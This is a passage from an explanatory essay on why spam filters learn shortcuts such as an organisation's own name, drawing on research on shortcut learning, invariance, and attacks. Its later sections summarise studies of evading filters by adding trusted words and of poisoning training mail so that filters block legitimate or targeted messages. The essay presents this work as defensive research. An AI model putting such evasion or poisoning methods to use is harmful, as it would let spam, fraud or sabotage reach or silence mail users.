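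Shah and colleagues proved their result for a network with one hidden layer on one artificial dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extended the theory in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. This makes the theory firmer, but it doesn't show how strong the bias is in a large language model.

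### When an early success stops further learning

A feature that a network learns quickly can keep it from learning others, an effect called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In logistic regression, a message changes each weight in proportion to the message's current error, y − ŷ. At the start of training, the error for a spam message is 0.5. Once the source cue has raised ŷ to 0.99, the error is 0.01, so the message changes the content weight only a fiftieth as much as it did at the start.

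In the two-cue example, this delays the content weight's rise to 2.20 but does not prevent it, because the 1% of messages on which the source cue is wrong continue to produce large errors. If the source cue were always right, the remaining error would shrink as the source weight grew.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the model's final response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features differ in strength and training couples them. The proof assumes two classes and an extremely wide network, whose output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

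They also tested ordinary networks. In one experiment, a network had to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, with colour as a misleading cue. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. The network's accuracy was 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0% on the test data.

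However, that failure can be explained without starvation. The experimenters had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the examples, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of the labels, and colour was the better cue in training. As in the two-cue example, even the best weights would have favoured colour.

Their experiment with photographs of celebrities is better evidence, because the network had to classify hair colour, which is visible in the picture. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data, so being male was a strong sign of dark hair. The network correctly classified 94.6% of all test pictures but only 40.4% of those of blond men. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which should reduce starvation according to the theory, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%. The pictures evidently contained enough information to classify most blond men correctly, but ordinary training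 had not used it.

Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful. If the strongest features are also reliable in deployment, learning little from the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting. The firm's name may be a strong and reliable feature for a filter that will only run at Harlow.

### Failure when the content cue is perfect

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed tasks that rule out both of the usual explanations. The content cue is always correct and needs only a linear boundary, while the spurious cue is sometimes wrong. They found two reasons why a linear classifier may still use the spurious cue.

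The first reason concerns the size of the weights. Logistic regression, trained for long enough on classes that a straight boundary can separate, approaches the classifier with the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. This is also the classifier with the smallest weights that still give every example a fixed minimum score. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the content weights needed to reach that score get larger as a dataset grows, which they suspect is because larger datasets contain more hard examples.

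Suppose the source cue gives the correct label for 990 of 1,000 messages. A classifier that uses only content needs weights large enough to classify the hardest of the 1,000 correctly. If it also uses the source cue, the content weights mainly have to classify the other ten, which probably include fewer very hard messages. The total weight is then smaller, so training favours using both.

Let r be the size of the content weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious cue takes the values −1 and +1, its weight w satisfies:

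1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, for example, the weight is at least 0.8. If r is 1, the exceptions are as demanding as the whole dataset, and the weight is at most zero. Nagarajan and colleagues call this failure a geometric skew.

The second reason, which they call a statistical skew, is that developers stop training after a limited time. At the start, every example has roughly the same influence on the weights. If the spurious cue is right 99% of the time, its weight initially grows 0.98 times as fast as the weight of an equally large content cue that is always right. Later steps reduce the spurious cue's relative influence, but very slowly. Halving the ratio of the two weights reached after 1,000 steps takes roughly a million steps.

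To isolate this effect, they trained neural networks on images in which a spurious cue was right half the time, then repeated the training with ten copies of each image on which the cue was right. Exact copies lie at the same points, so they don't change the widest gap. Even so, the second set of networks relied more on the cue. A firm's mail probably contains many near-identical notices and reminders, so its name might gain influence in the same way, though the experiment used only images.

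In the simplified tasks, linear models did not rely on the spurious cue when neither skew was present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes as well for real data and deep networks, and doubt that there is a single mechanism. Their results suggest that a classifier may not use a good content cue even when one is available.

### Does a larger model help?

A model is overparameterised if it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied whether overparameterisation makes shortcuts worse. They grouped the data by label and spurious cue, and recorded the error in the group where it was highest. For a spam filter, that group might be legitimate emails that don't contain the firm's name.

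In one experiment, networks of different widths were trained to recognise blonde hair in celebrity photographs, with each group of photographs given the same total influence on training. The narrowest network got 25.6% of the worst group wrong, while wide networks got more than 60% wrong. In a second experiment, on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds with misleading backgrounds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data. Average error fell with size in both experiments.

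Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A large model can fit an exception by using accidental details of that one example. In 1,000 messages from the two-cue corpus, a model that uses the source cue has to memorise about ten exceptions, while one that uses the content cue has to memorise about a hundred. Training tends towards small weights, and memorising fewer messages requires smaller weights, so the model learns the source cue. In simulations, increasing model size caused this harm only if exceptions were scarce and the spurious cue was less noisy than the content cue. When exceptions made up half the data, larger models did better on the worst group.

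These results aren't a reason to choose the smallest model available. Larger size did harm when each group had equal influence on training, which requires someone to identify the groups first. In ordinary training, the more relevant case for a firm that hasn't noticed its shortcut, models of every size did badly on the worst group. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) looked at ordinary training in more detail and found that larger size generally did no harm. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in the bird pictures and in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

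But a model can make fewer errors without relying less on the shortcut. *AGRO* (2022) also reports that larger size and better pretraining improved both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI but did not change the gap between them. Examples that contradicted the shortcut were still harder for the larger models, by about the same amount as for smaller ones.

### Following a name through GPT-2

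A language model has learned a lot about words before anyone trains it to classify texts. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested whether this knowledge protects it from using names as a shortcut. They trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in 72 of 24,862 reviews, or about 0.3%.

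For the test, Eshuijs and colleagues inserted each name into reviews of both kinds:

| Reviews | Original name | Name from positive training reviews | Name from negative training reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 84.1% right | 96.8% right | 54.3% right |
| Negative | 69.9% right | 33.4% right | 87.4% right |

With the original names, GPT-2 was right about 77% of the time, so it had learned something about sentiment, but misleading names lowered its accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, it misclassified every review with a misleading name. Accuracy fell by 4 points even when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and agreed with the label 80% of the time. By comparison, "harlow" was in 60% of the firm's ham.

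To find out how a name affected the result, the experimenters ran GPT-2 on pairs of reviews that differed only in the name. They copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how much the output changed. They found that the name affects the label in two main stages. Early layers, mostly the first, retrieve information associated with the name at its position in the text. Attention heads in the later layers, which are components that move information between positions, then carry it to the end of the text, where the model produces its label.

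One attention head in the last layers had by far the largest effect. It attended more to the two actors' names than to random names, and its output pushed the prediction directly towards a label. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model effectively reaches a decision from the name before it has processed the rest of the review.

The path accounts for much, but not all, of the shortcut. Copying only its values from a review with the "negative" name into one with a random name reproduced a little over half of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews and about two thirds of the gain on negative ones. Switching off the important heads reduced the average damage from misleading names from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy with the original names, which is good evidence that the heads cause much of the effect. However, Eshuijs and colleagues studied only inserted names in one small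 model and leave open whether other shortcuts follow a similar path.

### What pretraining can and cannot change

If pretraining raised the accuracy of the content cue in the invented corpus from 90% to 99.5%, the cue's weight would rise to ln 199, or 5.29. The content cue would then outweigh the source cue whenever the two disagreed, and the classifier would work equally well at another firm. But if the source cue is always right in training, no content cue can be more accurate.

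In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) show that a pretrained model can contain useful information about content that ordinary training doesn't use. They added a final linear layer to DistilBERT, the small network that did badly on new subjects in the ISOT news corpus, and trained only that layer to turn DistilBERT's representation of each text into a label. The texts were book reviews, news articles and film plots. Each collection had an artificial shortcut, such as inserted words that usually agreed with the label, and the shortcut was stronger in one half of the training data than in the other.

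They trained one version of this layer to minimise the average error, and another with an added penalty on rules whose predictive value differed between the two halves. In all nine experiments, the ordinary version was 2.2 to 11.7 points more accurate on data like the training data. When the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, the penalised version was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate.

Both versions had the same inputs and the same number of adjustable weights, so the difference must come from the training objective. The size of the gains is partly due to the test, which reversed the cue and so did more damage than an uninformative cue would have. In some experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues also mislabelled a fifth of the texts to keep the content cue from dominating, which favoured the shortcut.

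The choice of pretrained model matters too. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of similar design, on MultiNLI. They tested ten surface patterns that were associated with a label, including negative words, by editing each one out while keeping the meaning. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa's on six. For example, "never" is associated with contradiction in this corpus (odds ratio 2.86), but RoBERTa did not use the patterns for contradiction that BERT did. On film-review sentiment, the method found no pattern that the models depended on. A correlation in the training data therefore makes a shortcut possible, but a particular model may not use it.

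Developers can also prompt a large language model instead of training a classifier. A model that was never trained on Harlow's files cannot have learned from them that "harlow" means ham, but it may still carry shortcuts from its earlier training. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that some of large language models' performance comes from correlations between sentence structure and subject area. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because it could not confirm that those models were trained on the dataset thought to cause the problem. It did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering.

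An experiment with images suggests that instructions can partly reduce a model's reliance on misleading cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), GPT-4o answered 80.5% of questions correctly without a misleading cue and 42.9% with one. Asking it first to describe possible misleading features, and then to answer without relying on them, raised its accuracy with the cue to 58.1% and slightly lowered its accuracy without the cue to 78.6%. Asking three models to reason step by step, without such a warning, made no significant difference.

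These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Neither experiment compared a prompted model with one trained on the same confounded text, so neither shows how much a firm would gain by prompting a model instead of training it on its own mail. Any gain could disappear if the firm put examples from its files into the prompt, because its name would then separate the ham examples from the spam ones, just as it does in the training data.

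## When is an organisation's vocabulary sound evidence?

Graham considered it a strength that his filter had learned his interests. He received a lot of mail containing "Lisp", the name of a programming language, and so far no spam with that word, so he called it "effectively a kind of password" for writing to him. In an earlier program he had kept a list of such words by hand, including "Lisp" and his zip code, so that receipts from online orders, which otherwise look a lot like spam, would get through. The statistical filter learned such words from his mail, including many useful ones he hadn't thought of. When somebody tested the filter by sending him his own essay on spam, the essay got the lowest possible spam probability. As he explains in *Plan for Spam FAQ*, it was full of spam words but also of words like "spammers", which were common in his real mail.

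Graham wanted every user to have a separate set of probabilities. A new user could start with a shared "seed" filter, which would learn from that user's mail through two delete buttons, one for spam and one for everything else. He expected such filters to work better, to follow each user's definition of spam, and to be harder for spammers to defeat.

### What the password needs

The user's words are sound evidence that mail is legitimate only if they are common in wanted mail and rare in the spam that reaches the same user. Graham could check this because both of his collections came from his own mail. Harlow, the hypothetical firm, took its spam from elsewhere, so it can't tell from its counts how often the spam it receives contains its name. A recipient's details can even be evidence of spam. Graham found that the recipient's address in base-64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable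 string of characters, was a very good sign of spam.

Future mail must also resemble the mail that trained the filter. In Graham's first results, a filter trained and used on his own mail missed fewer than 5 spams per 1,000 and lost no legitimate mail. He says these figures aren't misleading because he recommends using a filter this way. That seems right, at least while his new mail resembles the old.

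An organisation's vocabulary is sound evidence only if spammers cannot easily find the words. Graham mentions a company that would run a customer's message through SpamAssassin and report whether it would be blocked. If every user's filter is different, a spammer has to send a test mailing after each change, which is why Graham had more hope for individual filters than for network-wide ones. A firm's filter falls in between, because its vocabulary differs from other firms' but all its employees share it. The strongest word in that vocabulary is probably on the firm's website.

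Finally, the classifier must do little harm to honest senders who don't use the words. Graham's filter wrongly flagged five of about 7,740 legitimate messages, though he doesn't trust the figure because the sample is small. He argues that a statistical filter's false positives closely resemble spam and tend to be the messages one would least mind missing. In one month his filter also let through four of about 1,750 spams, two because they happened to use words common in his legitimate mail.

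### The argument against single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take nearly the opposite view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding, no single feature should carry information about the label, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. In a competency problem with two labels, each label must have a probability of 0.5 given any one token.

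Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually occurs in positive reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They accept that the word is useful for classifying reviews accurately, but object that a classifier can score well by using it without understanding how reviews express an opinion.

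They also explain how such correlations could get into a dataset. Suppose that a token is equally common under both labels in an ideal population. Collectors draw examples from it, but whenever the token occurs with label 0, they throw the example away with probability r and draw another. Among the examples with the token, all those with label 1 survive, but only a share 1 − r of those with label 0. The probability of label 1 given the token is then:

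1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The probability is 0.5 if r is 0, 0.67 if r is 0.5, and 1 if r is 1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't lower the probability, and it makes the correlation easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues claim only that this way of collecting data approximates the result of many kinds of bias, not that people actually use it.

Harlow took its spam from elsewhere, which in effect discarded every spam message that contained its name, so r was 1. But the starting assumption doesn't fit a firm's mail, because Harlow's staff sign with the firm's name and most spammers have no reason to mention it. The name would therefore be more common in ham even if the firm had sampled its mail perfectly.

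### Measuring the association

Gardner and colleagues test each token with a z-statistic, which measures how far the observed share of a label lies from the share one would expect if the token carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples with the token, p̂ is the share of them with the label in question, and p₀ is the expected share, which is 0.5 for two equally common labels. Harlow's name occurs in 600 training messages, all of them ham, so p̂ is 1. The denominator is √(0.25/600), or 0.0204, so z is 0.5/0.0204, or 24.5.

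With thousands of tokens to test, some will have a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested a vocabulary of 28,000 words at a significance level of 1% and corrected for the number of tests, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. Harlow's tokens compare as follows:

| Token | Messages containing it | Share with the more common label | z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "harlow" | 600 | 100% ham | 24.5 |
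| "click" | 450 | 88.9% spam | 16.5 |
| "free" | 330 | 90.9% spam | 14.9 |
| "offer" | 240 | 83.3% spam | 10.3 |
| An intern's name | 3 | 100% ham | 1.7 |

The statistic separates the firm's name from the intern's, which Graham's original formula would score alike. Graham had noticed the same problem in his data. The token "dalco" occurred 3 times in his spam, and "optmails" occurred 1,223 times as part of a web address. Neither occurred in his legitimate mail, and both got a spam probability of 0.99. If each occurrence counts as a separate example, their z-statistics are 1.7 and 35. He later gave a slightly more extreme probability to tokens that had occurred more than ten times.

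But "click" is far above the threshold too. The z-statistic shows that an association is unlikely to be chance, but not whether it comes from the way spammers write or from the way Harlow collected its mail. By the definition of a competency problem, both words are spurious. If a spam corpus met that definition, naive Bayes would give every token a weight of about zero and would have no evidence to combine.

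A high z also describes only the data, and a model may not use the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava found correlated patterns that a trained model did not use. Gardner and colleagues tested whether ALBERT, a language model trained to classify sentence pairs, used such words. They gave it single words and compared the 50 with the highest z for each label to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. They acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

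Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model but argue against balancing every word. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs, and it would then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well, then all longer combinations, would eventually leave nothing to learn. They also argue that a word's usual meaning is a sensible default when a text gives little context. In a note that reads "See you at Harlow at ten", the firm's name may be most of the available evidence.

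### Would the label change if the word did?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that two properties need separating because neither implies the other. A word is informative if it helps predict the label. The label is invariant to a word if changing only that word would leave the label the same.

He shows this with an artificial grammar that produces restaurant reviews. In one version, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. A review of pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, where α is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the strength of the preference, so if α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. "Pizza" is informative, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" doesn't make the review negative. In another version, half of the positive and half of the negative reviews contain a negation. "Wasn't" is then uninformative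 by itself, although adding it to a review reverses the opinion.

Eisenstein concludes that developers should try to remove words that help predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change the label. He expects such correlations to be fragile, because how often people write about pizza changes more easily than what "delicious" means. Identifying these words takes knowledge of the subject, since almost any word in realistic text will be somewhat predictive.

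Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express the same intuition as two probabilities. For a given feature and label, the probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits would change the label of an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that has neither would give it that label. Both probabilities are close to zero for "Titanic" in a film review. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a good model has to use it, together with the words around it.

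They found that the difference matters in training. They tried to erase two features from a language model's internal representation, using data in which neither feature predicted the label. Erasing an irrelevant "!!" hardly affected the model's accuracy, but erasing how many words two sentences share, which is often necessary for judging whether one follows from the other, lowered it considerably.

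By this test, "harlow" belongs with "Titanic". Removing the firm's name from a customer's complaint doesn't make it spam, and adding the name to an advertisement for pills doesn't make it legitimate. But "free" gives the same result, at least if spam means unwanted mail sent indiscriminately, because deleting one word doesn't change how the message was sent. The test therefore separates "harlow" from "not" more clearly than from "free".

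A word can also help predict a label without affecting it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of moonlight and tides. The brightness of the night can help predict the tide because both depend on the phase of the moon, even though lighting up the night would not move the sea. Similarly, Harlow's name and a message's legitimacy may both depend on the sender having business with Harlow. If so, the name is good evidence for as long as that relationship lasts.

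In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) work out what a classifier gains by ignoring a clue like an organisation's vocabulary. They let Z stand for whatever should not influence the prediction, such as whose correspondence a message comes from. A classifier is counterfactually invariant if changing Z alone doesn't change its output.

How to approach this from ordinary data depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A spammer decides to advertise and then writes the text, so here the label causes the text. An invariant classifier's scores must then have the same distribution for every value of Z within each class. For example, Harlow's own ham should score like other firms' ham. Harlow can't check this with its original corpus, which contains no ham from elsewhere and no spam from its own mailboxes.

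Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier in training remains the best one in a new population if only the non-causal link between Z and the label has changed. The share of each label must stay the same, which is unlikely when a spam filter moves between firms. Even then, a classifier that uses Z may do better in any one population. In their tests on product reviews, an ordinary model did worse than chance when a misleading link between sentiment and helpfulness was strongly reversed. Models trained towards invariance did better after the reversal but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

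### The same filter in four situations

Suppose Harlow corrects its sampling and collects 1,000 spam messages from its own mailboxes, 100 of which contain its name. The name still appears in 600 of the 1,000 ham messages. With add-one smoothing, the name now divides the odds of spam by 601/101, or about 6, instead of 601. If the weight of "offer" is unchanged, a message with "offer" and the firm's name has a spam probability of 0.45, compared with 0.83 for one with "offer" alone. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 therefore delivers the message that contains the name and blocks the one that doesn't.

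If Harlow uses this filter only on its own mail, the name is sound evidence. Graham's conditions hold, and Gardner and colleagues' objection matters little because the firm wants its mail sorted and isn't testing whether a machine understands language. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's entry for Spambase likewise treats "george" as acceptable evidence in a personalised filter. The corrected weight is also safer, since the message with "free", "click", "offer" and "harlow", which the original filter delivered, now has a spam probability of 0.98.

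Harlow then sells the filter to a bank called Osterley, whose mail hardly ever mentions Harlow. At Osterley, the name "Harlow" is a shortcut. Graham and his critics would probably agree on this, since Graham would treat Harlow's filter as only a starting point.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) points out that a classifier limited to stable features is unlikely to be the best one in any particular population. To keep the benefits of both approaches, it proposes combining that classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that learns the local features from labelled local examples. Osterley might not need many examples. If its name occurs in 30 of its first 50 ham messages and 5 of its first 50 spam messages, the name already divides the odds of spam by 31/6, or about 5. Somebody still has to decide which features are stable, and "offer" might not qualify, since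 it may well be an ordinary word in a bank's legitimate mail.

A change of name can cause trouble even if the filter is used only at Harlow. The firm keeps the same staff, customers and mail servers, but people now write a name for which the filter has no weight. The score of a colleague's message about an offer rises from 0.45 to 0.83 overnight. Veitch and colleagues tested their models by changing words that should not affect the label and checking whether the predictions changed. The firm's change of name is in effect the same test, and the filter fails it.

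Graham saw something similar when two companies he had bought from started sending their newsletters through commercial mailing services. His filter caught both newsletters because their headers and text now looked much more like spam.

Harlow's filter can learn the new name as quickly as Osterley's learned "osterley", but it will be slow to unlearn the old one. If no new ham mentions "harlow", the name will become neutral only after it appears in another 500 spam messages. At the old rate of one in ten, that means 5,000 more spam messages. Spammers with old address lists may keep using the name in the meantime, and the filter will score their messages as less likely to be spam, even though the name is no longer good evidence of legitimacy.

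First-time writers to Harlow are a harder case, because the filter is in the right place and its counts are up to date. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 ham messages come from first-time writers, 10 of whom mention the firm's name, and all the spam comes from strangers too. Among strangers, the name occurs in 20% of the ham and 10% of the spam, so it should divide the odds of spam by only 2. The filter divides them by 6, so it underestimates the odds for strangers who use the name, including spammers. The other 40 honest writers don't mention the name, so their odds aren't reduced, and any of them who mentions an offer may be blocked.

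Suspicion of strangers is statistically justified here, since 1,000 of the 1,050 messages from them are spam. But a filter that blocked all 50 honest strangers would still deliver 95% of Harlow's ham, so the harm would be hard to see in the overall results. Graham had once hoped to use stricter rules for unknown senders, but he gave up the idea because an old friend may write from a new address, and losing such a message does too much harm.

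He also reports a false positive he calls bad, a message from somebody in Egypt that looked like Nigerian spam because it was written entirely in capitals. Losing a job application or a customer's first order would also be bad, so his remark about messages one would least mind missing doesn't cover this group. An invariant filter would give the stranger the same score whether or not she mentioned Harlow, but it would also lose a clue that helps with the rest of the firm's mail. Harlow's name can therefore be sound evidence for the firm's mail as a whole but poor evidence for mail from first-time writers.

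### Where the authors still disagree

The dispute is partly about purpose, since Gardner and colleagues want datasets that test understanding, while Graham wanted to keep spam out of his inbox. But Joshi and colleagues also disagree with Gardner and colleagues about what understanding requires. They argue that even an ideal reader's judgement depends on words like "not", so invariance to such words is the wrong goal for a model. Veitch and colleagues leave it to each analyst to decide which associations are spurious for a given use, whereas Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to keep many of the associations that balancing would remove.

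Bell and Wang found the same variety when they surveyed research on spurious correlations in machine learning. Very few of the papers used a formal causal definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or could do harm. These criteria lead to different conclusions about Harlow's name. The name doesn't indicate whether a message is an advertisement, and it works as a clue at Harlow but not at Osterley. A human secretary would probably use it, but relying on it could cause a stranger to miss out on a job.

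## What mistakes and attacks follow?

A filter that trusts an organisation's vocabulary can block honest messages without it (false positives) or deliver harmful messages that contain it (false negatives). Harlow will probably hear about a fraud that got through, but a job applicant whose message went to the spam folder may never learn why nobody replied. The recipient seldom finds out either, because a typical user rarely or never looks in that folder, as Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) point out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

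### Honest senders without the right words

Direct measurements of this harm are scarce. Peters, TREC and Singh each gave one error rate for all the ham in a test, without separating first-time senders from regular correspondents. The best filter on TREC's 2005 public corpus blocked 0.1% of the ham. If 5% of that ham had come from first-time senders, as at Harlow, and all the errors had fallen on them, the filter would have blocked 2% of their messages. Under the same assumptions, SpamBayes, which blocked 0.26% of the ham, would have blocked about 5% of their messages. Both figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and they depend on the assumed 5% share.

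A little more evidence about other organisations comes from Fomin's detector of malicious prompts, which raised many more false alarms on Enron's mail when its training data included none of that mail. A spam filter would have a different task and training data, so the effect may differ in size.

Published error rates for people who write in another dialect are hard to find, but it's easy to see how the errors could arise. "Kindly" is an ordinary word in much Indian and Nigerian business English. Suppose it occurs in 60 of Harlow's 1,000 spam messages and only 2 of its ham messages, because the firm's staff write "please". With add-one smoothing, the word multiplies the odds of spam by 61/3, or about 20. The filter would penalise a supplier in Lagos for a word that is better evidence of where she learned to write business letters than of whether her message is spam.

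Detectors that treat unusual behaviour as suspicious provide some indirect evidence. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier systems for finding hijacked email accounts. One used patterns of who writes to whom and had false-positive rates of 20% to 40%. Another compared each message with the sender's usual timing, metadata and writing style, and wrongly flagged 1% to 10% of honest messages. Both systems had records of each sender. Unfamiliarity is presumably an even poorer sign of bad intent in a stranger, but neither system tested this.

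### Adding trusted words to spam

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how easily spammers could exploit the words a filter associates with legitimate mail. They tested naive Bayes and logistic regression, which they call a maximum entropy filter. Both filters learned from 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. The test set held 10,000 later messages received by other users.

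They compared attackers with different amounts of information. Some had only public texts and public spam to work from, while others could also send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through:

| What the attacker had | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common words from public texts | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
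| Words more typical of public texts than of public spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Feedback on about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Feedback on about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The figures are ranges because the results varied with the choice of public text. Random dictionary words made the spam look worse, probably because a lot of spam already contained random words.

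Before the attack, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-positive rate. But some of its weights were much larger, and a single feature could supply 63% of the change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Stronger regularisation raised the number of words an attacker needed by 60% to 100%, but logistic regression remained easier to evade than naive Bayes.

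Lowd and Meek also added up to 100 words to each spam message, drawn from lists built with feedback from the filter. Between 63% and 87% of the spam that naive Bayes had blocked got through, depending on the list. Over 99% of the spam that logistic regression had blocked got through. They then retrained the filters with 5,000 additional messages, in which the spam had been altered in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. The retrained filters blocked almost exactly as much of the altered spam as the original filters had blocked of the unaltered spam.

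That is a strong result for retraining, but the retraining and test spam contained words from the same lists, so it shows only that a filter can recover from an attack it has been retrained on. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that the defence depends on retraining the filter faster than spammers find new words. They also set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, far more than most firms would tolerate, and found the filters more vulnerable at 5%.

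The experiments provide less evidence about organisations' names, because the added words came from a dictionary of ordinary English and the filters were trained on many people's mail, so no firm's name is likely to have influenced them much. At Harlow, by contrast, the firm's name alone outweighed three suspicious words, and a spammer could find the name on the firm's website without sending any test messages. The attack should therefore be easier against a filter trained on one organisation's ham and somebody else's spam, though Lowd and Meek did not test such a filter.

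### Poisoning the training mail

An attacker can also change the filter itself by sending messages that end up in its training data. Nelson and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes with TREC's 2005 corpus. They assumed that the attacker could choose the text of the messages but not their headers, and that the victim would correctly label every one as spam. The messages were full of words common in legitimate mail, so training on them raised the spam scores of legitimate mail.

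Adding about 100 such messages to 10,000 ordinary ones gave the attacker control of 1% of the training messages and made the filter misclassify 36% of the ham. The attacker's share of the tokens was much larger, because the attack messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many tokens as all the original mail.

In a more selective version, the attacker tried to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by guessing some of its words. The experimenters added 300 poisoned messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and tested the attack on 20 legitimate messages. Guessing 30% of a message's tokens was enough to change the classification of 12 of the 20 targets (60%), though the percentage is rough because the sample is small.

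Nelson and colleagues mention that such an attack might use the names of competing companies, products and employees. At Harlow, outsiders' names would probably be especially vulnerable because they appear in few ham messages. Suppose a supplier called Tilbury appears in three of the firm's 1,000 ham messages and in no spam, so its name divides the odds of spam by 4. Twenty poisoned messages containing "tilbury" and "harlow", about 1% of the enlarged corpus, would make "tilbury" multiply the odds by about 5. "Harlow" would still divide them by about 29, because it occurs in 600 ham messages. The poisoning would therefore harm an occasional correspondent far more than the firm's own staff.

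Nelson and colleagues also tested two defences. One measures how each new message affects the filter's accuracy on a small sample of known mail, and rejects messages that do too much harm. It caught every message from the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the selective attack, because that attack's effect shows only when the targeted message arrives. The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds after each round of training. It kept ham from being labelled spam during the broad attack, but it put almost all the spam in the "unsure" category, so the user has to sort it.

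### When the deception needs the vocabulary

Spammers who add words to an advertisement are trying to fool the filter. Someone impersonating Harlow's finance director, however, mentions the firm, its projects and her colleagues to convince the recipient. The message therefore contains the trusted tokens even if the attacker has never thought about how the filter works.

An attacker who hijacks a work account can send phishing emails from the employee's real address through the firm's own mail server, and the mail program may add the employee's usual signature. This is called lateral phishing. Ho and colleagues studied it in 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent in 2018. They identified 1,902 lateral phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. Among organisations sampled at random, 14% had at least one incident in seven months.

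Most of these attackers made little use of what they could have read in the accounts. Ho and colleagues sorted the messages into 180 incidents, and only 7% relied on specific details about the recipient or organisation. About a quarter used the organisation's name in their wording. Most messages announced a shared document or warned of a problem with the recipient's account, in terms that would have worked at almost any firm. Because the trust came mainly from the sender's account rather than in-house jargon, this study is better evidence against trusting familiar senders than against trusting familiar words.

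The messages were still hard to distinguish by their vocabulary. After removing signatures and uncommon words, Ho and colleagues found 444 distinct words across all the incidents, with "document", "view" and "attach" among the most frequent. In a random sample of 1,000 emails from the same dataset, 176 used no words outside that set. A filter that blocked mail for using the same words as these attacks would also block many ordinary office messages. Timing would not help much either, since 98% of the incidents took place on weekdays and over 80% fell within the account holder's normal working hours.

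Ho and colleagues warned that attackers might later use old emails to write more specific messages. In 2018 that would have taken effort for each recipient, but with language models it now takes much less.

### Phishing written by language models

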